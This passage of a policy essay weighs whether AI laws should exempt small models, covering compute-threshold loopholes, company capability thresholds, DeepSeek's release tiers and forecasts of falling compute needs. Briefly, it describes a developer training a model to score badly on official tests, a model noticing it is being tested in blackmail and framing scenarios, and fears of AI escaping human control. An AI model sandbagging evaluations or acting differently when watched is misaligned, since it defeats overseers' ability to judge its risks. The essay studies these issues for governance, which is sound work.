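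The tenfold figure is shaky because several of the examples behind it compare the size of a student model with the size of its teacher, and a student can be ten times smaller without being as good. The cleanest reported comparison is between distilled models and ordinary ones with the same performance. The best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger model, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected studies that found this saves 20 to 76 percent of training compute. They suggest halving the compute line for expanded models, or cutting it by 80 percent to be cautious.

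The fourth technique is spending more compute on each answer. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, a further thousandfold increase in inference can raise the saving to between 1,000 and 10,000 times. Their remedy is to convert the excess inference into its training equivalent and add it to the count. (Their worked example describes an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 operations as a factor of a thousand, when it is ten thousand, but the proposal doesn't depend on the slip.)

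The table below applies these remedies to the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Technique | Proposed remedy | EU line (normally 10^25) | US state line (normally 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with 15 percent extra compute | Add it to the count | Exempt, at 7.2 × 10^23 | Exempt |
| Distillation from Llama 3.1 405B | Apply full duties if the teacher is above the line | Covered | Exempt, because the teacher is at 3.8 × 10^25 |
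| Distillation from any teacher | Lower the line tenfold | Exempt, below 10^24 | Exempt, below 10^25 |
| Model expansion | Lower the line by up to four-fifths | Exempt, below 2 × 10^24 | Exempt, below 2 × 10^25 |
| 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Add the training equivalent | Covered, at about 6.3 × 10^25 | Exempt |

Most of the remedies leave this model exempt, which is consistent with their purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos want equally capable models to face the same duties, and say their fine-tuning rule should not cover models weaker than those the threshold already targets. The remedies would stop a developer from keeping a near-frontier model just below the line, but they do much less about a model whose training compute is 16 or 160 times below it.

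The two remedies that reach the small model do so only in the EU, and they are also the hardest to apply. A rule based on the teacher can be applied only if someone knows which model the teacher was. A company could train a large model, never release it, and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos admit that catching this depends on whether regulators check for unreleased models. The rule would also cover a weak chatbot that had learned from a strong teacher, so the chatbot's developer would need a quick way to contest being covered.

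The Commission instead excluded the teacher's training compute from the student's total. It does count the compute for generating private training text, but Llama 3.1 405B would have to generate nearly 12 trillion tokens, more than three-quarters of the 7-billion-parameter model's training data, before that model's total reached 10^25 FLOP. The Commission partly closed the expansion loophole by requiring developers who build on existing weights to include the compute used to train those weights.

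Counting inference compute is even harder, because the person using a model decides how much to use for each answer. The same weights would be exempt on one computer and covered on another, and the developer of an open-weight model wouldn't know which. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that high running costs will discourage developers from exploiting this loophole. That may hold for a company serving millions of customers, but an attacker may need only a few good answers. The attacker must still recognise a good answer among many bad ones, which is easier when the answer is a program they can run than when it is a laboratory procedure.

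Extra training on a narrow skill remains the largest gap. It can take less than 1 percent of the original compute, too little to trigger the EU's one-third rule or the proposed 15 percent rule. A rule strict enough to catch it would also cover many of the 80,000 modified Llama models on Hugging Face, along with the students and hobbyists whom a compute line is supposed to exempt.

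## The case for judging models by what they can do

A compute threshold exempts any model trained with less than a set amount of computation, whatever the model can do. Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that this is a poor way to find dangerous models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers, draws on her essay. The alternative is to test what a model can do and exempt it only if it scores low enough. Many small models would still be exempt, but someone would have to test them first.

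### Why size is a weak guide

The case for compute thresholds rests on the assumptions that more compute makes models more capable and that more capable models are riskier. Cohere disputes both. Developers can make a model more capable without much more training compute by fine-tuning it, cleaning its training text or changing its architecture. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats in images, and a year later another group did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Among language models, Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

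These comparisons are weaker than they look. The language-model example compares parameter counts, but the laws set their thresholds in compute, so the example is strong evidence against a parameter limit and weaker evidence against a compute threshold. Both examples also compare newer systems with older ones, so they mainly show that developers can get more ability from the same amount of compute over time.

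On the second step, Cohere compares compute to wattage. The same wattage is harmless in a refrigerator and dangerous in a dangling live wire, and a model's risk likewise depends on its training data, its safety training and where people use it. Most of Cohere's examples are ordinary harms such as bias and misinformation, and Cohere warns that compute thresholds could distract safety teams with "hypothetical" risks. But its point about specialized models does apply to catastrophic risk. Models for code and biology have typically used far less compute than general language models, so a single threshold for all of them is much too high for some.

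Lowering the compute limit enough to stop Puri's simulated fraud and disinformation campaigns, described earlier, would also stop legitimate work. Puri measured five kinds of such work, including protein structure prediction, spam detection and training a recommendation engine, and each needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. This is mainly an argument against restricting access to chips, because most of the campaigns' compute goes into running models, which a training threshold doesn't count. But Puri adds that someone who used AI to design a deadly pathogen might also need very little compute.

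Cohere wants regulators to examine the models that score highest on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, with separate rankings for different types of model, and to consider other criteria, such as how many people a model affects. Puri would test models for specific harmful abilities, such as deception or skill at tasks with both peaceful and military uses, and review flagged models further or restrict access to them. Neither would drop compute altogether. Puri calls capability tests a complement to compute rules, and Cohere wants clearer standards for counting compute where regulators keep using it.

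The difference between these proposals matters a lot for small models. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models can already do something dangerous, and a regulator examines only the top 5 percent, or 50 models. At least 250 dangerous models would go unexamined because others scored higher. A ranking, like a compute threshold, finds the most capable models, and small models will rarely be among them. Puri's version can catch a small model ranked far from the top, if the regulator sets a fixed level of ability that counts as dangerous.

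### From a feared harm to a tested limit

Several AI companies already judge models against fixed levels of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed 12 company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. Cohere's policy is one of the three without them.

A developer starts by naming a harm and describing how a model could help cause it. The most common harms in the policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research that runs much faster because AI does it. The developer then defines the ability that would make the harm possible. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR surveyed, one threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic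 technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon and use it.

The definition also needs a baseline. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, a new model can't avoid the "High" level merely because other companies have since published equally helpful ones. Under its policy, Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, and that wording may allow a model to be exempted for this reason.

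Next the developer tests the model using strong elicitation, which means trying hard to get its best performance. Otherwise, a low score might reflect poor instructions, missing tools or a refusal to answer. Seven of the 12 policies include a commitment to elicitation. The tests range from automatic question sets to trials with people. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used a public biology benchmark and also measured how much the model helped novices.

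Even a good test can underestimate what users will later achieve, so the developer should act before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. If T is that level, g the improvement that later techniques might bring and e the possible error in the test, precautions should begin at

s = T − g − e

For example, if a score of 60 percent would be dangerous, later fine-tuning might add 10 points, and the test could be off by 5 points, then the developer should act at 45 percent. The allowances for fine-tuning and test error are guesses, but leaving them out assumes that both are zero.

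Finally, the developer specifies which precautions apply when a model crosses the threshold. Of the 12 policies METR reviewed, 11 include measures to protect weights from theft, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. All 12 include safeguards on use, but many of these safeguards work only while the company runs the model itself. If a small model planned for open-weight release crosses a threshold, the main precaution left may be to withhold the weights.

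Companies don't run every test on every model. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a policy document that METR hosts, sets out when to run "lighter-touch" and full evaluations. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed, defined as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. A new small model would rarely meet the first condition. Although the policy judged models by capability, it used an adjusted measure of compute as a first filter, alongside a rule that accounted for new techniques.

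### How Anthropic and OpenAI have classed smaller models

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. The model's *System Card* (2025), a report on its abilities and safety tests, places it in Anthropic's "small, fast model class", a label based on speed rather than a published parameter count. Anthropic tested whether the model could help people produce dangerous weapons and found only limited risk. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* gives this as the reason the company released it under AI Safety Level 2, the less restrictive of the two sets of safeguards it was then using. Anthropic released the larger Sonnet 4.5 under Level 3, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

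Haiku got lighter precautions because of its test results, which is how a capability rule should work. That decision doesn't justify lighter precautions for other small models, or even for Haiku if its weights were public, because Anthropic runs Haiku on a service it controls and can add safeguards later.

OpenAI had earlier reached a different result for a pair of its own models. METR reports that both o1-preview and o1-mini, the smaller and cheaper of the two, reached OpenAI's "medium" risk level because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. OpenAI would have been wrong to assume that the smaller model belonged at a lower level. The levels are broad, so the shared rating doesn't mean the two models were equally capable.

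Anthropic's reports from 2026 show how a company can use a stronger model to judge a weaker one, although these models aren't small. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had already assessed. Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance Anthropic's capability frontier, according to its *System Card* (2026), but Anthropic still tested it for the risks in its policy. Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned behaviour very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnets, so a model can be riskier than its predecessors without advancing the frontier.

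Such comparisons save work, but they are valid only if the weaker model has safeguards at least as good as the stronger one's. If a company considers a powerful model safe because it blocks dangerous requests, it cannot conclude that a weaker model is also safe if users can remove that model's safeguards.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem when it prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. It delayed the release for more safety tests and described the main ones in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). To learn how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a skilled attacker retrained it, the researchers fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, then tested the altered versions.

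The altered models performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might give the public slightly more biological capability, but not substantially more. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

This is better evidence than a test of the model as released, because it covers some of the altered versions users might make. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions without the original safeguards have since appeared. However, the test covers only two fields and the methods that OpenAI tried.

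Transformer's opinion piece makes a different criticism, that OpenAI judged its model against a changing standard, under its own framework and without outside oversight. The objection to a changing standard is strong for the comparison with other open models, because each release raises the standard for the next. It is weaker for the comparison with o3, whose rating relied on a fixed level of ability. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests, so the public couldn't tell whether either company had done any.

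### DeepSeek's three release tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, published rules for deciding when to release a model's weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the 12-page document. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek considers what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough.

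It then places the model in one of three tiers for each area:

- L1 covers models weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer them online and publish their weights.
- L2 covers models that match or beat the strongest open-weight model but remain behind the global frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close they come to its "red lines", apply strict safeguards and get approval from its ethics committee. Before publishing weights it must also test the model without external guardrails and consider a staged release.
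- L3 covers models at or above the frontier. DeepSeek may not publish their weights unless its analysis finds a documented safety margin before the red line.

DeepSeek's policy doesn't exempt small models. DeepSeek makes the comparison separately in each area. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that a model can trail the leaders overall and still have a worrying ability in one field. DeepSeek also decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. According to Inc. Russia, if DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin for an L3 model, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities.

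Most small general-purpose models would fall into L1, and that tier has a serious weakness. Imagine a cyberattack test on which a score of 50 is dangerous, the best open-weight model scores 45 and the frontier is at 70. A DeepSeek model that scores 52 is in L2 and needs the full analysis. If a competitor then publishes an open-weight model that scores 60, DeepSeek's unchanged model drops to L1, even though it is still above the dangerous level.

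If the two models need similar hardware, DeepSeek could reasonably reply that publishing the weaker one adds little risk once the stronger one is public. But if the stronger one needs a server and the weaker one runs on a laptop, the release gives the same dangerous ability to people who could not run it before, and lets them use it where no hosting company can notice. A comparison of test scores leaves out this difference, though it may not matter much for a determined attacker, who can easily rent a server. The policy has DeepSeek estimate a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, which could correct the problem if the company does so for L1 models too.

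The table sorts the rules in this section by their points of comparison.

| Rule | Point of comparison | Does the bar rise as published models improve? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "High" level for biology | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| Google DeepMind's first CBRN level | Attackers without generative AI | No |
| Cohere's benchmark ranking | The highest-scoring models | Yes |
| OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss | o3 and other open-weight models | Partly |
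| DeepSeek's L1 tier | The strongest open-weight model | Yes |

The moving bars show only how much a single release would add, so they can't justify an exemption on their own.

Outsiders will also find it hard to check how DeepSeek applies its red lines. The company bases them mainly on expert judgement, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, and the ethics committee consists of its own staff. However, DeepSeek commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to evaluate one of its V4 models, and Concordia published the results in November.

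### What tests miss and what they cost

When a model is exempted before anyone tests it, the lack of bad results may be mistaken for evidence of safety. The Bulgarian report cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6 percent, or about 31, of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. The other 826 or so may be harmless, but the count is not evidence that they are.

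Tests can also falsely reassure. Puri warns that benchmarks quickly become outdated and that a dishonest developer could train a model to score badly on official tests while keeping its harmful abilities. A regulator can partly guard against this by fine-tuning the model before testing it, but it would need skilled staff and access to the weights. Puri expects such a regulator to be hard to set up.

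A model can complicate tests even when its developer is honest. Willison (2025) quotes a passage from the Haiku 4.5 system card about scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The model often remarked that it was in a test, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in real situations. This problem mainly affects tests of what a model is inclined to do. The risk of deliberate misuse depends more on what the model can do when someone pushes it, and fine-tuning can reveal some of that even if the model initially holds back.

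Cost is the strongest objection to testing every model, and a cheap automatic screen would remove much of that cost. Suppose one of 1,000 small models is dangerous, and the screen catches 90 percent of dangerous models while wrongly flagging 5 percent of harmless ones. About 51 models would then need a full evaluation instead of 1,000, and the screen would have a one-in-ten chance of missing the dangerous one. If a screen flagged 5 percent of the 857 Chinese models, about 43 would need full evaluations, spread over several years, which nine large companies could afford.

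The same screen would be unworkable for the million or more models on Hugging Face, since 5 percent of them is at least 50,000 models. The developers of the original models would have to do most of the testing. They could fine-tune each model for dangerous tasks and then test it, as OpenAI did, so that hobbyists would not each have to test their modified copies. A single evaluation would then cover many of the copies. It would not cover a copy trained with better data or methods than the original developer tried, or a small model built from scratch for one dangerous purpose.

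## The case for setting the line by where capabilities are heading

Finding no dangerous abilities in a model with 7 billion parameters is a good reason to release it this year, but a law that exempts all models of that size also covers the ones developers will train in five years. People who want the line set by where capabilities are heading can accept that nearly all small models are harmless now. They object to a lasting exemption because the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling.

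### How long a safe size stays safe

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute buys. Suppose it improves by a constant factor g each year. An ability that takes C0 operations to train today will then take, after t years,

C(t) = C0 / g^t

and the time until some smaller amount L is enough is

t = ln(C0 / L) / ln(g)

The table applies this to an ability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the line in the California and New York laws. Estimates of g differ widely, so the three rates are only illustrations.

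| Yearly gain (g) | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The last column uses the training compute of the 7-billion-parameter model from earlier sections. Even at the slowest of these rates, the compute needed for the ability would fall to that level in under five years. The formula doesn't show whether 7 billion parameters can store everything the ability requires.

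The cost of reaching a fixed ability falls faster than the number of operations needed, because chips also improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the two trends, citing a finding that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubled about every two years. With g = 3, the cost of a fixed ability would then fall about 4.2-fold a year. A $100 million training run today would cost about $1.3 million after three years and $73,000 after five. Something similar has already happened in image recognition, where the cost of training a system to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. A compute threshold doesn't account for cheaper chips, even though they let many more people afford the same number of operations.

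Good test results at the frontier can justify exempting models below it, but only for a limited time, which the formula can estimate. If regulators have tested models trained with up to F operations and found none with a certain ability, the ability presumably needs more than F operations today. Exempting only models trained with fewer than L operations should then keep the ability out of exempt models for at least ln(F/L)/ln(g) years. With F at 10^26, L at 10^25 and g = 3, that is about two years.

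That date is only as reliable as the assumption of steady progress. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If a jump of that size came on the day the exemption began, the two years would shrink to less than four months.

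### Why large models usually come first

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the companies that spend the most, gets a better model for the same money.

They illustrate this with a large AI company, a mid-sized firm and an individual, all of whom want some "Capability X". As training becomes more efficient, the large company reaches it first, then the mid-sized firm, and later the individual. By then the large company has moved well beyond it. In practice, leading companies have also kept raising their budgets and increasingly keep their best methods to themselves, so their lead can grow even while older capabilities spread.

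This supports a compute threshold, since a new danger from general-purpose models will probably appear first in a model above it. But an attacker needs only a model good enough for the job, and a better one matters only if defenders are using it.

On some tasks, a better model adds little. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, smaller developers catch up completely and the leaders' advantage for defence shrinks. Defenders may be even worse off in biology because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

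Abilities are expected to appear first in large models and reach smaller ones as training gets cheaper, but this pattern can fail in two ways. If a company publishes a large model's weights, everyone gets its abilities at once, without waiting for training costs to fall. And a specialised model that needs little compute might have a dangerous ability that no large model had shown before. The argument from the trend is about general-purpose models whose abilities later appear in smaller ones, so it can't be used to predict a small system with no large predecessor.

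### Using the warning

Adaptation time is the period between the first large model with a dangerous ability and the first widely available model with it. People can use this time to build defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm an ability is likely to do without changing who has it. It sorts the measures by when they act. If terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, better intrusion detection can discourage the attempt, automatic software patching can make it fail, and backup power in hospitals can limit the deaths if it succeeds. Pilz and colleagues suggest defending against pathogens by controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could still work after the knowledge needed to make a pathogen has spread.

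Dealing with a risk takes time, because somebody has to identify it, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood.

Defences are ready in time only if people can detect a dangerous ability and build defences against it before it becomes widely available. Suppose a company's tests reveal the ability three months after the first model acquires it, and building a defence takes another 30 months. If the ability becomes widely available once it needs a tenth of the original compute, and the compute needed falls threefold each year (g = 3), the lag is about 25 months and the defence arrives eight months late. At g = 6, it arrives about a year and a half late. The delay could be longer if the developer never tests the large model, because the public may learn of the ability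 only when somebody uses it.

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the same interval an "adaptation buffer". Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks developers can lengthen it by delaying the release of open equivalents and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a weapon. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. If she was right, how long small models can remain exempt depends partly on how much governments have done since.

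### A fixed line ages in both directions

A fixed threshold catches more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 they forecast 45 to 148, with a median of 81. They also expect the number added each year to keep growing, which could strain regulators and burden developers whose models are no longer unusual. Most of these models will be well behind the best models of 2028, so a law aimed at the most advanced models would have little reason to cover them, although a couple of hundred models is still a tiny number next to the million on Hugging Face, and large companies train many of them.

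Models below the line also improve. With g = 3, a model trained three years from now with just under 10^25 operations would match one trained today with about 2.7 × 10^26. The first trend is a reason to raise the threshold, and the second is a reason to lower it.

Toner distinguishes policies with frontier targets, such as finding out how close companies are to building AI that surpasses people, from policies with fixed-capability targets, such as keeping terrorists from getting a model that can help them engineer smallpox. A threshold for tracking the frontier has to rise as the frontier advances, while a threshold for containing a fixed ability has to fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. Arguments about whether a threshold is too high or too low often remain unresolved because the two sides want to use it for different purposes.

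The EU's AI Act gives reasons to move its compute threshold both up and down. Its standard for systemic risk rises as the most advanced models improve, and Heim and Koessler conclude that the threshold would have to rise too. But the Act also directs the Commission to amend the threshold as technology develops, for example when better algorithms make it possible to build a more dangerous model with the same compute. Heim and Koessler accept that the threshold could move either way. They would normally expect a threshold below the frontier to burden many harmless models, but think it could be justified if society doesn't adapt fast enough to what models can do.

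A regulator could avoid choosing a number by tying the line to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning find that such lines catch a fairly stable number of models, which is convenient for an office with a fixed staff. But the strongest exempt model would improve both because the line allows more compute as the largest run grows and because developers learn to get more from the same compute. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, which is roughly a fourfold increase each year. If that continued and g were 3, the strongest exempt model would gain as much each year as it would from a twelvefold increase in compute today. A relative line is therefore reasonable for monitoring the frontier, but very poor for containing any particular danger.

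### Raising the line after safe experience

The best case for raising the threshold comes from Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written when GPT-4 was among the strongest models. It proposed a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the compute expected for GPT-5. Companies would test every model above the threshold for skills such as helping with biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, and regulators would restrict a model only if the results warranted it. If the whole generation turned out to be harmless, the threshold could go up again. Only a handful of rich companies would ever have to pay for tests.

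This makes sense as a way to find a new danger when it first appears, but the article doesn't say what should happen afterwards. A footnote says that dangerous abilities will probably trickle down to smaller models, but it calls the choice between raising and lowering the line "a tricky debate" and doesn't pursue it.

Raising the line to the level that companies have just tested would leave no margin. In the formula above, L would equal F and the exemption would expire at once, because next year's models of that size could do things this year's tests didn't cover. The proposal can still work, but only because testing continues above the line. If the larger models keep passing, the smaller ones are probably fine too. If a larger model fails, regulators know roughly how long they have before smaller models reach the same level, and they would need the legal power to lower the threshold again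 in that time.

Transformer also notes that some versions of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered any model with abilities similar to a model trained at the threshold. As training became more efficient, such a rule would cover smaller models without an amendment. The article calls the idea "a bit of a fudge". Someone would still have to measure smaller models' abilities to know which ones the rule covered.

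### Lowering the line over time

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *Time* for a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train an AI, which governments would lower as training became more efficient. He said he might allow one exception, for systems trained only on biology problems, without text from the internet and not to the point where they could talk or plan. Yudkowsky fears a general system that escapes human control and kills everyone. Someone who mainly feared an engineered pandemic would instead set a stricter limit for biology, as the US executive order did later that year.

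Others have proposed ways to decide when the limit should move. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower it to compensate for better algorithms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil whose members would review the limit at least once a year. Yearly reviews may be too infrequent. If g were 16, the compute needed for an ability could fall from the EU's line to the budget of the 7-billion-parameter model between two yearly meetings.

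The most detailed draft, by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the draft limits training compute instead.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
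|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

People could keep using existing AI models and could own up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few hobbyists. Such a cluster could perform 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years to perform 10^24. The coalition's technical body could approve exceptions, even above 10^24 operations, for safety evaluations, self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses it considered safe.

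These limits are far stricter than any current law. Training the 7-billion-parameter model would need inspectors on site, since it took about 63 times the compute that triggers monitoring. Fine-tuning it with 1 percent of its original compute would need no permission. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal to train.

The draft has no schedule for lowering the thresholds. The head of the technical body could change them immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Scher and colleagues rely much more on stopping the trend by banning research into better training methods. They want to hold g at 1 in the formula, so that the compute needed for an ability stays the same and the thresholds don't have to fall.

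### Harmless research and ordinary computers

A line set by forecast will cover harmless models. GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI published for safety research in 2022, took about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so an equivalent project would need written approval from two governments under the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues accept such burdens because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and because they think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is intolerable. For a reader who shares that view, having an inspector at a university computing centre is a minor burden. It is much harder to justify to someone worried about a specific kind of misuse that no model has yet been shown to support.

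For misuse, a more modest rule would avoid most of the burden. Regulators could leave the exemption alone until a frontier model shows the dangerous ability, then lower the line in step with the expected fall in compute while others build defences. How far the line must fall depends heavily on g. Suppose the ability appears at 10^26 FLOP and the defences take two years. With g = 3, the line would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25, close to the EU's current line. With g = 16, it would have to fall to 3.9 × 10^23, and the 7-billion-parameter model would lose its exemption. A legislature could therefore write the rule without knowing g, but not predict whom it would affect. The particular ability may also not follow the average trend, so regulators would need new tests of small models to correct the line.

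The other difficulty is that a falling line eventually reaches ordinary equipment. One H100 running for a year at half its rated speed performs about 1.6 × 10^22 operations. At g = 3, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today would be within that chip's reach in about eight years, and at g = 16 in a little over three. Toner compares the problem to a world where bombs needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land was a suspect because soil contains traces of it. Bernardi and colleagues think that controls on a fixed ability would one day extend to individual citizens, which they call impractical and undesirable.

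The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* raises a related objection from the history of nuclear weapons. Limiting their spread took decades of diplomacy, constant spending and even military confrontation, and the limits were somewhat enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for AI, but only as long as training a dangerous model takes thousands of them.

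Scher and colleagues agree with much of this. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they want to stop the research that would make it necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that research, few enough to monitor through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and their plan would protect computer owners' privacy largely by limiting some of AI researchers' freedom.

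Toner would use restrictions only to gain time, and would put most of the effort into defences. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, will stay cheap while defending against them remains infeasible. They add that even where defences eventually prevail, attackers may have better tools for a while. Toner concedes that the time gained may be too short, and she doesn't apply her argument to AI that escapes human control. Her approach looks fairly promising for cyberattacks, because a company can distribute a software fix in days, although many operators install fixes late. The case is weaker for pathogens, since vaccines and protective equipment take far longer to produce and deliver.

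A falling line also leaves gaps, whatever number is chosen. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI after training, reports that no existing compute threshold attaches duties to inference. Lowering the thresholds wouldn't change that. It also wouldn't affect weights that people have already downloaded, so a government that waits for the first dangerous small open-weight model before lowering the line will be too late to restrict that model.

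## The case that a new kind of small system could be dangerous

With existing methods, large models acquire an ability first and smaller ones follow as training gets cheaper, which gives people some time to prepare. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects the worst danger to come from a method nobody has found yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that human-level intelligence may need very little computation, and that the first system to have it could go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within two years. People might not get to see the danger in a larger model first.

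The harm Byrnes has in mind is human extinction. He thinks language models of every size lack the ability he is worried about, so his argument gives no reason to fear the 7-billion-parameter model from earlier sections. He disputes the broader claims that every system trained with so little compute is safe and will stay safe.

### An algorithm nobody has found

Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that a better method exists. He believes that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one general learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank. The instructions for building it must fit in about 25,000 genes, which also specify the rest of the body. Yet this design, which has hardly changed since people lived on the African savannah, enabled them to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models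 don't have.

He thinks language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. Imitation quickly makes them useful, in his view, but he expects them to struggle where nobody has written anything to imitate. In a March 2026 interview, Doom Debates' *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, he imagined sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years without new training data, and doubted that they would build on their own knowledge as people have. He also said that he would probably have underestimated the models' progress if forced to guess, and that he no longer predicts they will "plateau".

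Even if he is wrong about the limits of language models, a method that needs much less computing power could still exist. Very capable AI would then exist before the method was discovered. That AI might help people defend themselves, or it might find the method sooner.

Byrnes expects a sudden jump because a system that doesn't imitate people gets no head start. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it well past that level takes little more. A new method would attract attention only once it did something language models couldn't, and he thinks it would be almost finished by then. He guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at working things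 out in essentially every field.

### From the brain to one graphics card

Byrnes made his hardware estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.) The brain sets an upper bound, since a good algorithm shouldn't need more computation than the brain uses. He starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who counted signals passing through synapses, the connections between nerve cells:

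(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 signals per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second

Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. This range is a speed, whereas training compute is measured as a total number of FLOP.

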